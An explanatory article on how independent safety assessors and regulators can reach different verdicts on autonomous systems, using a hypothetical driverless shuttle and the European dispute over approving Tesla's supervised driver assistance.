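# When Safety Assessors and Regulators Disagree About an Autonomous System: Approval, Assurance Cases and Liability

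## What do safety assessors and regulators each decide?

An autonomous system is a machine or software system, such as a driverless car or self-navigating ship, that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Its developer is the organisation that designs it, and its operator is the organisation that runs it in service. One company can be both.

Before an autonomous system enters service, an independent safety assessor and a regulator may both examine it. The assessor is a person or body outside the development team that judges whether the safety argument and evidence are adequate. The regulator is a public authority with legal power to approve, restrict or withdraw the system. They can read the same file and reach different conclusions, partly because the law and their contracts require them to answer different questions.

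### What is in the file

The file is usually an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. People tend to leave out the argument. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), written for people who review trials of self-driving vehicles in Britain, warns that without an argument a safety case is just a mass of information, and nobody can tell where evidence is missing. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) similarly criticizes the older practice of collecting the documents that standards call for and treating them as proof.

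A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as test results or an engineering analysis, and the argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. An assumption is a condition taken as true in the argument. The operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, are the places, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which the developer claims the system is safe. The acceptance criterion is the test a risk must meet to count as acceptable.

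An invented driverless shuttle, which will serve as the example throughout, shows how these fit together.

| Part | In the shuttle's assurance case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle is safe enough for public service in all weather, day and night |
| Acceptance criterion | At most 3 injury collisions per million km |
| Operating conditions | The roads on its route, in any weather, at any hour |
| Evidence | 1.2 million test km without an injury collision, of which 9,000 km were in heavy rain at night |
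| Argument | The test record meets the criterion and the tests resemble the service, so the service will meet it too |
| Assumptions | The software in service is the version the developer tested; pedestrians behave as they did during the tests |

The assessor finds the claim about heavy rain at night unsupported, but the regulator approves all-weather service. The shuttle later hits a pedestrian at night in heavy rain.

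The assessor was troubled by how little the 9,000 km driven on wet nights could show. If collisions happen independently and at a steady rate, *n* kilometres without an injury collision show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 1.2 million km, that limit is 2.5 injury collisions per million km, just inside the target. For 9,000 km, it is about 333 per million km, more than a hundred times the target. A shuttle with ten times the target rate on wet nights would still have about a three in four chance of completing the 9,000 km without an injury collision. To support the wet-night claim from mileage alone, the developer would need roughly a million kilometres in those conditions without an injury collision.

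None of this shows that the shuttle is dangerous in the rain, because a claim can be unsupported without being false. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by splitting an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* items of evidence for the claim and *s* against, and the usual settings, belief is *r*/(*r*+*s*+2), disbelief is *s*/(*r*+*s*+2) and uncertainty is 2/(*r*+*s*+2). Eight items in favour and none against give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. No evidence either way gives an uncertainty of 1 and no disbelief. The shuttle's assessor has little evidence either way about wet nights, so the uncertainty is close to 1.

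Herd and colleagues also explain that a claim with an assumption attached holds only under that assumption, as does every larger claim that rests on it, unless someone separately works out how likely the assumption is to be true. If the shuttle's developer had assumed that sensors work as well in heavy rain as in drizzle, the whole all-weather claim would depend on that assumption. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence, such as the shuttle's low mileage on wet nights.

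### Assessing, certifying and approving

An assessor judges whether the safety argument is adequate. Under *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), a guide from the Independent Safety Assurance Working Group, a panel run by four British professional bodies, the assessor judges whether the safety requirements suit the planned use and whether the system meets them. The assessor can therefore object to the requirements themselves as well as to the evidence. In *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments*, Froome (2005) says the assessor should also check whether the organisations involved will keep the system safe over its lifetime and whether the assumptions are valid.

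Certifying is narrower because it starts from an existing rule. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work, defines certification as a third party's statement that a product, process or the like has been shown to fulfil specified requirements. The certifier does not decide whether those requirements are the right ones. If the rule for shuttles required only dry-road braking tests, the certifier could correctly certify the shuttle even if it had never been driven in the rain. ISO/IEC also note that such a statement gives no legal guarantee by itself. In the European Union, the certifier is often a notified body, a private or public body that a member state has designated to certify products against EU law.

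Approving a system means giving permission. In U.S. trade law, the U.S. Code's *Subpart definitions* describes an approval procedure as a mandatory administrative process for permitting someone to produce, market or use a product, and a conformity assessment procedure as a way to determine whether the product fulfils a technical regulation or standard. An approval can be conditional, meaning that the permission is limited by place, time, number of units, supervision or further evidence. For example, the shuttle's regulator could have allowed only daytime service or required a supervisor on board during heavy rain.

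People confuse the three acts because one body often performs two of them. *Regulating the safety of autonomous vehicles using artificial intelligence* (Kemp, 2018) describes how EU type approval works for ordinary cars. The manufacturer supplies a dozen or more pre-production vehicles for testing, and if the model meets the requirements, the national authority both certifies it and authorises its sale. The roles are more separate on British railways, where, according to Kemp, an independent body generally has to underwrite a proof of safety before it goes to the regulator.

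Company news makes the terms even more confusing. In March 2026, TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification firm, issued a "formal recommendation" for the safety management system of Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, according to S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system*. EVMagz reported that TÜV SÜD had also audited the safety case programme of the robotaxi company Waymo against an industry best practice and an international standard. Gatik (2025), which runs driverless trucks, announced that TÜV SÜD had reviewed its "methodological approach" to the safety case. These are useful checks on a company's safety process, but a company with a sound method can still build a weak safety case for a particular truck on a particular road. A good audit also doesn't give a company permission to operate its vehicles.

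Zenzic says reviewers of a British trial, such as test sites, insurers and highway authorities, should "accept" that it may go ahead once they have seen enough evidence of diligence. They should not "approve" or "certify" the safety case. The organisation running the trial remains responsible for the accuracy of the safety case.

### Who appoints them, who pays, and what they see

An assessor works under a contract or an internal work order. The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Assessors* (2015) explains that the client may be the system's producer, purchaser or funder. The organisation under examination may well be paying the assessor, therefore, and a manufacturer usually chooses and pays its certifier too. By contrast, legislation creates a regulator, and taxes or fees fund it. An applicant that dislikes the regulator's reputation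 for strictness can't normally choose another one in the same country.

Independence therefore has to depend on something other than who pays the assessor. ISO/IEC define it as freedom from another's control or authority, and treat impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome, as separate. The working group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) allows the assessor to be an independent person, department or organisation, usually with more separation for more critical systems. An assessor can therefore work in another department of the developer's own company. Froome's test is more practical and probably better. The assessor should be sheltered from pressure to change an opinion, and a searching assessment should help the assessor's career instead of harming it.

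The group's procurement guidance rules out a contract that pays the assessor only if the client accepts the report's conclusions. The assessor also shouldn't write any of the safety case or choose between design options, because doing so would give the assessor a stake in the result. Froome describes a contractor asking the assessor to rewrite a section the assessor has just rejected. The assessor should instead explain what is wrong and point to published guidance. A project may also feel pressure to keep an ineffective assessor, because dismissing one looks like interference.

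Under the procurement guidance, assessors should have timely access to everything they need, including the developer's own test and quality records, and they may watch tests or run their own analyses. But a component supplier may withhold documents for commercial reasons, or trade restrictions may prevent assessors from getting them.

The evidence a regulator sees depends on the law it works under. It may receive the safety case, the assessor's report and answers to its questions, and in some fields it also collects reports from systems already in service. Other reviewers may get less. For example, Zenzic allows an organisation running a trial to show them an abridged safety case. This is reasonable for a road authority checking a short trial, but it would be a poor basis for judging the shuttle's performance in the rain.

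The assessor's report is normally advice. Froome wrote that the project team could overrule it in British defence projects. Under the Code of Practice, an assessor whose judgement is rejected should still make best endeavours to tell the people responsible for safety what that judgement means for the system's operation and, where appropriate, should also tell the safety authority.

### Why novelty matters

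Assessors and regulators can use settled standards and decades of service records to judge a new model of lift or a conventional train, but they have much less of either for autonomous systems. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles only on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules require automated driving to match or exceed that of a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They also require audited safety management and continuous monitoring in service.

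Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, says that the draft took roughly ten years and emphasises the safety case over any single performance threshold. This emphasis is sensible for a machine that meets so many different situations, but it leaves a lot to judgement. Britain was still settling its own test in September 2026, when ITS UK, a transport industry association, commented on draft safety principles in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Those principles cover, among other things, how a vehicle adapts to the weather.

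Service history takes a long time to build. Kemp cites a RAND Corporation calculation that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The shuttle's target is easier to test because injury collisions are more common than deaths, but its developer still had too little driving data from wet nights.

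Software can change after it has been validated, but Kemp points out that most methods of validating safety-critical software assume that the version the engineers checked is the version that goes into service. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act with delegated authority, adds that traditional assurance cases rely on a fairly stable product and evidence, with people managing each change, and that autonomous systems make all of these harder to assume. One remedy is to state the limits in the assurance case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI in physical machines such as robots, recommends naming the exact system and model versions in the main claim and listing the changes that require fresh validation. An update to the shuttle's rain filter would be an obvious change to list, since it could make some of those 9,000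 km irrelevant.

### Three kinds of legal claim

After the collision, the pedestrian may want compensation, and someone may want the approval overturned. These are separate matters.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. To claim it, the pedestrian must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, which is a legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm them. Without that duty the claim fails, however careless the defendant was. A court would have to decide separately whether the developer, the operator, the assessor and the regulator owed this duty, because each did something different before the collision.

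Product liability is liability for harm caused by a defective product. Here, the dispute is over whether the shuttle itself was less safe than people were entitled to expect, and whether that defect caused the injury. In many legal systems, the pedestrian need not prove that anyone was at fault. The pedestrian would usually sue the manufacturer, which here is the developer.

In a public-law challenge, a court reviews a public authority's decision. The judges consider whether the regulator had the power to approve the shuttle, followed the required procedure and made a rational decision based on the relevant material. They don't usually decide for themselves whether the shuttle is safe in the rain. If the challenge succeeds, the court will typically set the approval aside or send it back for a new decision. Neither outcome by itself compensates the pedestrian. A developer can bring the same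 kind of challenge when a regulator refuses approval.

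## Why can two competent bodies judge the same system differently?

The shuttle's assessor and regulator disagreed about wet nights, but neither may have made a mistake. They may have answered different questions or applied different acceptance criteria. They may also have relied on different evidence, considered different operating conditions or made different statistical assumptions. Even with identical estimates of the risk, they could disagree about whether a wrong approval is worse than a wrong refusal. They also answer to different funders and critics. More evidence can settle some of these disagreements, but not those about values.

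### Different questions

A notified body can correctly certify a shuttle that an assessor rejects, because it only checks the shuttle against an existing rule.

European railways formally split assessment between two kinds of body. EU law requires an independent assessor, known as an assessment body, to examine significant changes to the railway. ASBO Cooperation's *Working method of the Assessment Body*, a guidance document for these assessors, describes the work of notified bodies as "standard based checks" against technical specifications. An assessment body instead uses professional judgement to decide whether the system is suitable to fulfil its safety requirements.

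The guidance exists because assessment bodies disagreed about what their job was. In October 2018, an official at the EU Agency for Railways reported that people across the industry, sometimes within one company, understood the same legal articles differently. Some assessment bodies examined a company's risk analysis in depth. Others thought they only had to check that the company had followed each required step. This second group expected a separate independent safety assessor (ISA) to do any deeper technical work, but EU railway legislation mostly does not include that role. A railway could therefore receive an assessment body's report without anyone independent having checked the technical analysis.

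National safety authorities are supposed to accept an assessment body's report without repeating the work, and they couldn't safely do that with superficial reports. Under the guidance that the cooperation group accepted in June 2019, assessors must choose the areas they consider most dangerous, whatever risk class the company gave them, and follow the company's work there from start to finish. The guidance doesn't record how many assessment bodies had taken each view. Still, these assessors disagreed while working under the same regulation and inspection standard. Assessors of autonomous systems have fewer settled rules, so they have at least as much room to misunderstand each other.

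The two bodies can resolve this kind of disagreement by comparing their instructions, without more testing or a debate about values. The rail guidance makes this easier by requiring the final report to state its scope, its limitations and any findings the company still disputes.

### Different acceptance criteria

If both bodies ask whether the shuttle is safe enough, they still have to decide how safe that is. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) includes several very different answers for driverless cars. One report popularised the idea of deploying them once they are 10% better than human drivers. Other research suggested that cars four to five times as safe might be tolerable, but that only a hundredfold improvement would be broadly acceptable. A car twice as safe as a human driver would meet the 10% threshold but not the other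 two.

The judgment also depends on which human drivers the car is compared with. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. A vehicle that only uses the safest roads could easily have a better record than the state's average driver while being no safer than human drivers on those same roads. Koopman and Widen add that the average American driver has an older car without the latest safety features, and that the average includes drunk drivers. Regulators can collect better data on all of this, but whether to include drunk drivers in the comparison is a policy choice.

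The two bodies could still disagree about how to apply the shuttle's own criterion of at most 3 injury collisions per million km, although it looks more precise. Suppose the shuttle drives 5% of its distance on wet nights, when it has 30 injury collisions per million km, and has 1 per million km the rest of the time. The overall rate is 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 1 = 2.45, which meets the target. A regulator who applies the criterion to the service as a whole would pass this shuttle, but an assessor who applies it to each condition would fail it because the wet-night rate is ten times the target.

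The two bodies could agree on every number here and still disagree about whether people who walk home on wet nights should face more danger because everyone else faces less. Koopman and Widen regard a lower total risk as necessary but not sufficient. They quote another researcher's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which may be unacceptable even though it saves a net 900 lives. The assessor's interpretation is also the more natural one for the shuttle, because the developer claimed that it was safe "in all weather, day and night", not just on average.

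### Different evidence and operating conditions

Two careful reviewers may look at different parts of the same file. The rail guidance lets assessment bodies check samples and decide for themselves how deeply to check low and medium risks. If the shuttle's developer had classed rain as a medium risk, one assessor might have opened the wet-night test records and another might not.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as evidence. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls for AI systems on a scale from 0 to 3. Their scores matched on 18 controls and were within one point on 29. They mostly differed where a document described a control but they had nothing to inspect, such as when the documentation mentioned scanning for vulnerabilities but no automatic check enforced it. Similarly, the shuttle's developer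 might write that the vehicle slows down in heavy rain, and one reviewer might accept that statement while another asks for the speed logs. This kind of disagreement is the easiest to settle because the developer can hand over the logs.

Agreement is harder when nobody has settled how much evidence is enough. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report on a workshop where six British regulatory and assurance bodies, from fields including nuclear power, shipping and aviation, discussed autonomous inspection robots. The evidence they listed included simulations, physical tests, proof that human operators can step in, and an explicit statement of assumptions. The organisers kept the answers anonymous and didn't measure disagreement, but participants who discussed a railway robot said that the lack of established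 standards or benchmarks complicates approval. Without a benchmark, each body has to decide for itself how much weight to give simulations relative to physical tests.

The two bodies may also interpret the operating conditions differently. If the conditions include "all weather", the regulator might picture ordinary rain in the shuttle's city, while the assessor includes a cloudburst that floods the road. In an experiment by Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), reported in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, groups of experts rated the hazards of a driverless pod. They received the same description of the pod but gave different ratings because they made different assumptions about it and about the hazard.

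Operating conditions can include infrastructure failures as well as weather. Koopman and Widen mention overloaded mobile networks and power cuts that disable traffic lights, either of which could affect hundreds of vehicles at once. A body that counts a city-wide power cut among the shuttle's operating conditions will want evidence that another body would not think to request.

The mix of test conditions matters too. Wet nights made up 0.75% of the shuttle's test distance. If they make up 5% of its service, the tests included less than a sixth of the wet-night driving needed to match service. More testing can fix that, once both bodies have agreed on the list of conditions. How rare a storm must be before the developer can leave it off that list is partly a question of values, because it depends on how much risk people should have to accept.

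### Different statistical assumptions

The shuttle's two upper limits, 2.5 injury collisions per million km overall and about 333 on wet nights, come from the same calculation. If collisions are independent and occur at a steady rate of *r* per million km, the chance of driving *d* million km without one is e^(−*rd*). The upper limit is the rate at which the chance of having no collisions is 5%. Solving e^(−*rd*) = 0.05 gives *rd* = ln 20, or about 3, so the limit is about 3/*d*.

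The regulator can conclude from the overall limit that the shuttle meets its target, while the assessor concludes from the wet-night limit that nobody knows whether it does. The regulator has assumed that dry afternoons are a fair guide to wet nights, and the assessor has assumed that they are no guide at all. Both assumptions are probably too strong. The steering and much of the software work the same way in the rain, but the cameras may not, so the developer would need evidence about them before using the dry kilometres to support a claim about wet nights.

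Even the figure of 2.5 could easily change depending on what each body counts. A single injury collision during the tests would have raised the limit to about 4, so the two bodies could reach opposite conclusions if they disagreed about whether a bruised passenger counts as injured. If the developer had replaced the driving software halfway through the tests, a reviewer who counted only the last 600,000 km would get a limit of 5. Koopman and Widen see the same problem with adding up miles across software updates. They also doubt that crashes are independent, because every vehicle in a fleet may run the same software, so one faulty update could cause a cluster of serious crashes.

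Two reviewers could accept all the test data and all of these assumptions and still disagree because they held different beliefs before the tests. Statisticians describe such beliefs with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible collision rates. A gamma distribution with shape *a* and rate *b* is convenient here. Its average is *a*/*b*, and after *d* million km without a collision, the shape stays the same and the rate becomes *b* + *d*.

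An unsure reviewer might have a prior with shape 1 and rate 0.1, and a sceptical reviewer might have one with shape 3 and rate 0.3. Both expect 10 injury collisions per million km. The unsure reviewer thinks new shuttles vary a lot and some are excellent, while the sceptical reviewer thinks most are mediocre and very few are excellent.

| Probability that the shuttle meets the target | Unsure reviewer | Sceptical reviewer |
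|---|---|---|
| Before any tests | 26% | 6% |
| After 1.2 million km without an injury collision | 98% | 83% |
| After 1.8 million km without an injury collision | 99.7% | 95% |

For the unsure reviewer, the probability after 1.2 million km is 1 − e^(−3.9), or about 98%, because 3 × (0.1 + 1.2) = 3.9. For the sceptical reviewer, it is 1 − e^(−4.5) × (1 + 4.5 + 4.5²/2), or about 83%, because 3 × (0.3 + 1.2) = 4.5. If approval requires 95%, the unsure reviewer approves the shuttle and the sceptical reviewer refuses it, although they started with the same average and saw the same tests.

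Further evidence would remove this disagreement. Another 600,000 km without an injury collision would bring the sceptical reviewer to 95%. The reviewers could also compare the reasons for their priors, since the sceptical reviewer may have watched several earlier shuttles do badly. The tests provide little evidence about wet nights, however. If each reviewer applies their original prior to wet nights alone, the 9,000 km move the unsure reviewer from 26% to 28% and the sceptical reviewer from 6% to 7%.

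Real reviewers rarely have such precise numbers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can put a reliable absolute probability on a safety case. Some practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) called the methods for assessing confidence too immature for critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is insufficient for assurance, so reviewers have to judge the design and the reasoning behind it as well as the test distance. Their prior beliefs, most of which are never written down, can then influence the decision even more.

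### Different costs of being wrong

Choosing a 95% threshold involves a judgement about which mistake is worse. Let *p* be the probability that the shuttle meets its target, *A* the loss from approving a shuttle that misses the target, and *R* the loss from refusing one that meets it. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *A* from approving and *p* × *R* from refusing, so approval is the better choice when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *R*). A 95% threshold therefore amounts to treating a wrong approval as 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

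| A wrong approval is | Approve above | Unsure reviewer (98%) | Sceptical reviewer (83%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as bad as a wrong refusal | 80% | Approves | Approves |
| 19 times as bad | 95% | Approves | Refuses |
| 99 times as bad | 99% | Refuses | Refuses |

The regulator and the assessor could therefore agree that the probability is 83% and still disagree about the shuttle. The regulator may be thinking of night workers who have no other bus and the crashes that human drivers would cause in the shuttle's place. The assessor only has to say whether the evidence supports the claim, and so may not consider the night workers. Approving wet-night service would be much harder to justify this way, because even at the unsure reviewer's 28%, a wrong refusal would have to be more than two and a half times as bad as a wrong approval.

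The formula simplifies by treating a shuttle that just misses the target the same as one that misses it by a factor of ten. Better evidence can improve the inputs, such as how many people would use the night service or how badly they would be hurt in a collision, but it can't settle how many delayed benefits are worth one injury. Koopman and Widen describe a utilitarian argument that higher road deaths now could be justified if they speed up a technology that later saves many more lives. They object that this glosses over the ethics of exposing today's road users to extra risk in the hope that the technology matures. Two people can fully understand the utilitarian argument and still disagree about whether to accept it.

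### Different incentives

Khastgir and colleagues explain that a higher rating under the car industry's main functional safety standard obliges a developer to do more rigorous and more expensive work. They write that this always pushes the industry towards lower ratings and can make the ratings inconsistent. An assessor paid by the developer may feel some of the same pressure, especially if the developer will soon need an assessor for its next vehicle. But assessors also have a reason to be strict, because one who passes a dangerous shuttle may struggle to find other clients.

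Even honest people are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports a conclusion they already hold. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. An engineer who has spent three years making the shuttle safe will find it easier to notice its 1.2 million clean kilometres than its 9,000 wet ones. This is a good reason to have an outside assessor, but one who has worked with the project team for years may develop the same bias.

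The regulator has different concerns, including political ones. A minister may want the country to look welcoming to new technology, or may want to look tough after a crash. Koopman and Widen give a hypothetical example, based on an investigation of Tesla, in which a company's cars keep crashing at emergency scenes. Public pressure forces the company to change its software before anyone knows whether human drivers do worse in the same situation.

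The regulator is also more likely to be blamed for harm that follows an approval than for harm that follows a refusal. If it approves the shuttle and someone is hit, newspapers can name the victim, but if it refuses a good shuttle, the people hurt in ordinary cars instead will never know that the refusal played a part. A regulator that fears blame will therefore tend to demand too much evidence, although one that answers to an impatient government may demand too little.

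It's unclear how strongly any of this affects decisions about autonomous systems. More evidence probably helps indirectly, by leaving less room for wishful thinking or excessive caution. If a system had driven a million kilometres on wet nights without incident, a biased reviewer and a fair one would find it hard to disagree by much.

### How often do reviewers agree?

Nobody seems to have measured how often assessors and regulators agree about the same autonomous system. The closest evidence comes from mostly small studies in which several people rate the same hazards or review the same safety case.

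The pod experiment is the most relevant. Khastgir and colleagues divided 12 people with experience of automotive safety assessments into three groups of four. The pod had a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel, pedals or trained safety driver, so it was much like the shuttle. Each group rated two events. In one, the pod drove into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other, it braked when it shouldn't have. The rating combines how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. It runs from QM, which brings no special requirements under the standard, through A, B and C to D, the strictest.

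In the first round, all three groups gave different ratings for both events. The researchers then shuffled the groups, and two of the new groups gave a C to the collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, while the third gave it QM, three levels lower. A C rating would require a great deal of extra safety work, and QM would require none.

The researchers then gave the groups rules for scoring severity and controllability from measurements such as speed and distance. The groups again gave three different ratings for each event. After the researchers reshuffled the groups, they all rated the unintended braking A but still disagreed about the collision. They also disagreed about how often the situations arise, for which the researchers had written no rules because they expected every group to give the same answer.

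This probably exaggerates how much assessors disagree in a real assessment, because the participants had limited information and only 25 minutes per round. But real teams also have trouble agreeing. The developers of a driverless vehicle that protects road works needed several iterations to reach a common result, according to *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017).

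There is less evidence about whole safety cases. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues report that two of them independently looked for faulty reasoning in three real safety cases. In the safety case for a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically, one reviewer found 15 flaws and the other found 18, with only 4 in common. In one for all of Europe's airspace, they found 10 and 8, again with 4 in common. In one for a nuclear waste store, one reviewer found 3 and the other found none, and they later agreed that one of the 3 wasn't a flaw.

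These figures overstate how much the reviewers disagreed. The aircraft plan repeated the same weak inference, which one reviewer marked only the first few times and the other marked every time. The study also used two reviewers to catch more flaws, not to test whether they agreed. Even so, each reviewer missed flaws in the airspace cases that the other caught, which is a decent argument for having more than one.

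People agree much more when they have a detailed scoring scheme and a fixed description of the system. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol, eight people used the same scheme as an earlier rater and reached the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. Such a scheme can settle disagreements about evidence and definitions, but it helps less when experts disagree about what good practice is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses, and the experts disagreed most where the stakes were highest. Their disagreements were consistent because they had different approaches to clinical care.

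Discussion can help assessors who disagree, or at least bring them to a single answer. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes how staff at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 ways in which lung treatment could go wrong. For half of these, their scores for severity, frequency or ease of detection differed by more than 5 points on a ten-point scale. The staff then met and agreed on every score. Such a meeting may bring out facts that some people had missed, but the most confident speakers may also sway the scores.

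Language models used as reviewers have also given different ratings to the same assurance case. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, asked four models to rate four assurance cases from 1 to 5. The models' average ratings were similar, all between 2.5 and 3.75, but their agreement on individual ratings ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. The researchers also had no public set of correct reviews to compare the ratings with, and without one it is hard to say which reviewer, human or machine, is right.

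Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, had two hospital teams separately list everything that could go wrong with two antibiotics, then compared the lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported. Seven of the incidents were missed doses, which neither team had listed.

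## How did Europe come to disagree about Tesla's driver assistance?

Tesla's driver assistance system can steer, brake and accelerate a car on motorways and city streets, but a driver must supervise it the whole time, so it is not autonomous in the way the shuttle is. The dispute also involves several national regulators and outside experts rather than one regulator and one appointed assessor. The comparison is still useful because the regulators are all judging the same system under the same law, and much of the argument has been public.

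The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's driver assistance system on 10 April 2026. Tesla called the system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, until the autumn, when it changed the name to Tesla Assisted Driving. By early December, twelve of the EU's 27 member states had authorised it and several other authorities had expressed doubts. A committee of all 27 member states may vote on it on 15 December.

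### The legal route for new vehicle technology

EU authorities approve vehicle types in advance, whereas US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the authorities check them afterwards, as RDW explains. The existing rules for driver assistance are in UN Regulation 171. Tesla's system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road, and it doesn't fully comply with those rules, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

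Article 39 of the EU vehicle approval regulation provides an exemption for new technologies or concepts that conflict with existing rules. The manufacturer must explain why its technology conflicts with those rules, describe what it has done to keep the vehicle at least as safe as they would have made it, and present test results that prove this. If it does, the national authority must grant the approval, subject to authorisation by the European Commission.

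While the Commission is deciding, the national authority can grant a provisional approval that is valid only in its own country. It must send the Commission and the other member states a file with the manufacturer's explanations and test results. Each of those states may then accept the approval for its own territory. Ford has also used Article 39, to get approval for hands-off driving on motorways.

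EU-wide authorisation depends on the Technical Committee for Motor Vehicles, where each member state has a representative. A qualified majority requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The vehicle regulation and the general rules for such committees, *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011), determine the consequences of a vote.

| Result of the vote | In the committee | On appeal |
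|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority in favour | The Commission must authorise the system | The Commission must authorise the system |
| Qualified majority against | The Commission may not authorise it | The Commission may not authorise it |
| Neither | The Commission may not authorise it | The Commission may choose |

After an unsuccessful vote, the Commission can bring an amended proposal back to the committee within two months or take the original to an appeal committee within one month. The member states are also represented on the appeal committee, where the same majority applies. If they are still divided, the Commission can authorise the system without a qualified majority in favour.

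Under the regulation, the existing national approvals would expire six months after the Commission adopts a formal decision refusing authorisation. A failed vote alone doesn't start the six months, although Jakobi writes that it does. A refusal has to go through the same committee procedure, so if the states can't agree either to authorise the system or to refuse it, the provisional approvals could apparently stay in force for a long time.

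Even after a refusal, cars built in line with the provisional approval before it ended could go on sale or enter service in any state that had accepted it. Lawmakers seem to have had newly built vehicles in mind, and the article doesn't make clear whether Tesla would have to switch off software it had sent to older cars as an update.

If the Commission does authorise the system, it can impose restrictions, such as a maximum number of vehicles, and it must start adapting the ordinary rules to the technology. A vote about one company's product can therefore affect what every manufacturer may sell. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objected early on that an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities on the basis of a single national approval.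 The committee isn't entirely secret, since the Commission must keep a register of its agendas, summary records and voting results, but outsiders have no formal part in its discussions.

### What RDW tested

RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. During that time, Tesla named expected approval dates on social media. In November 2025, RDW replied that it expected Tesla to demonstrate compliance in February 2026, but that it was not yet clear whether the schedule would hold. RDW approved the system in April.

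After a debate in the Dutch parliament on 16 June, RDW described its work in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It had carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. Testing took more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with the system, and compared the test vehicles with recent Teslas that didn't have it. Its data experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed the company's statistical analysis.

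This examination is more thorough than accepting the manufacturer's figures. RDW also increased how often Tesla must report from yearly to monthly, and it can investigate further or impose measures if it finds a problem in the reports.

However, RDW has stated its conclusion in two ways. When it announced the approval, it said that strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". After the June debate, it said "at least as safe". The second version is closer to the legal test, which requires only equivalent safety. Neither version means that a driver with the system is safer than one without it, although RDW also says that proper use of driver assistance contributes positively to road safety.

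RDW added that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". If that means there were no injury collisions, the calculation used for the shuttle gives an upper limit of about one injury collision per 8 million km. But RDW didn't define a relevant incident. The figure also measures the driver and the system together, so it doesn't show how many crashes the system would have had without an alert driver to prevent them.

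Even 24 million km provides little evidence about fatal crashes, because they are so rare. If ordinary drivers have five fatal crashes per billion km, a system with ten times that rate would still have about a 30% chance of driving that far without one.

### How other authorities reacted

RDW quickly asked for EU-wide approval. Alvarez (2026), in *Dutch regulator RDW notifies EU of plan to approve Tesla FSD (Supervised)*, reports that RDW's head of type approvals, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, said drivers could use the system in all road conditions, including narrow streets with cyclists. But EVMagz reported that officials in Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway questioned how the system handled speed limits and icy roads, and whether the words "Full Self-Driving" would mislead drivers. Norway isn't an EU member and has no vote on the approval.

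Some of these officials viewed the technology favorably. According to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* (2026), a Danish regulator wrote that Teslas had performed very well in Copenhagen's rush hour, and a Swedish investigator was "generally positive" about automated driving as long as it followed the rules.

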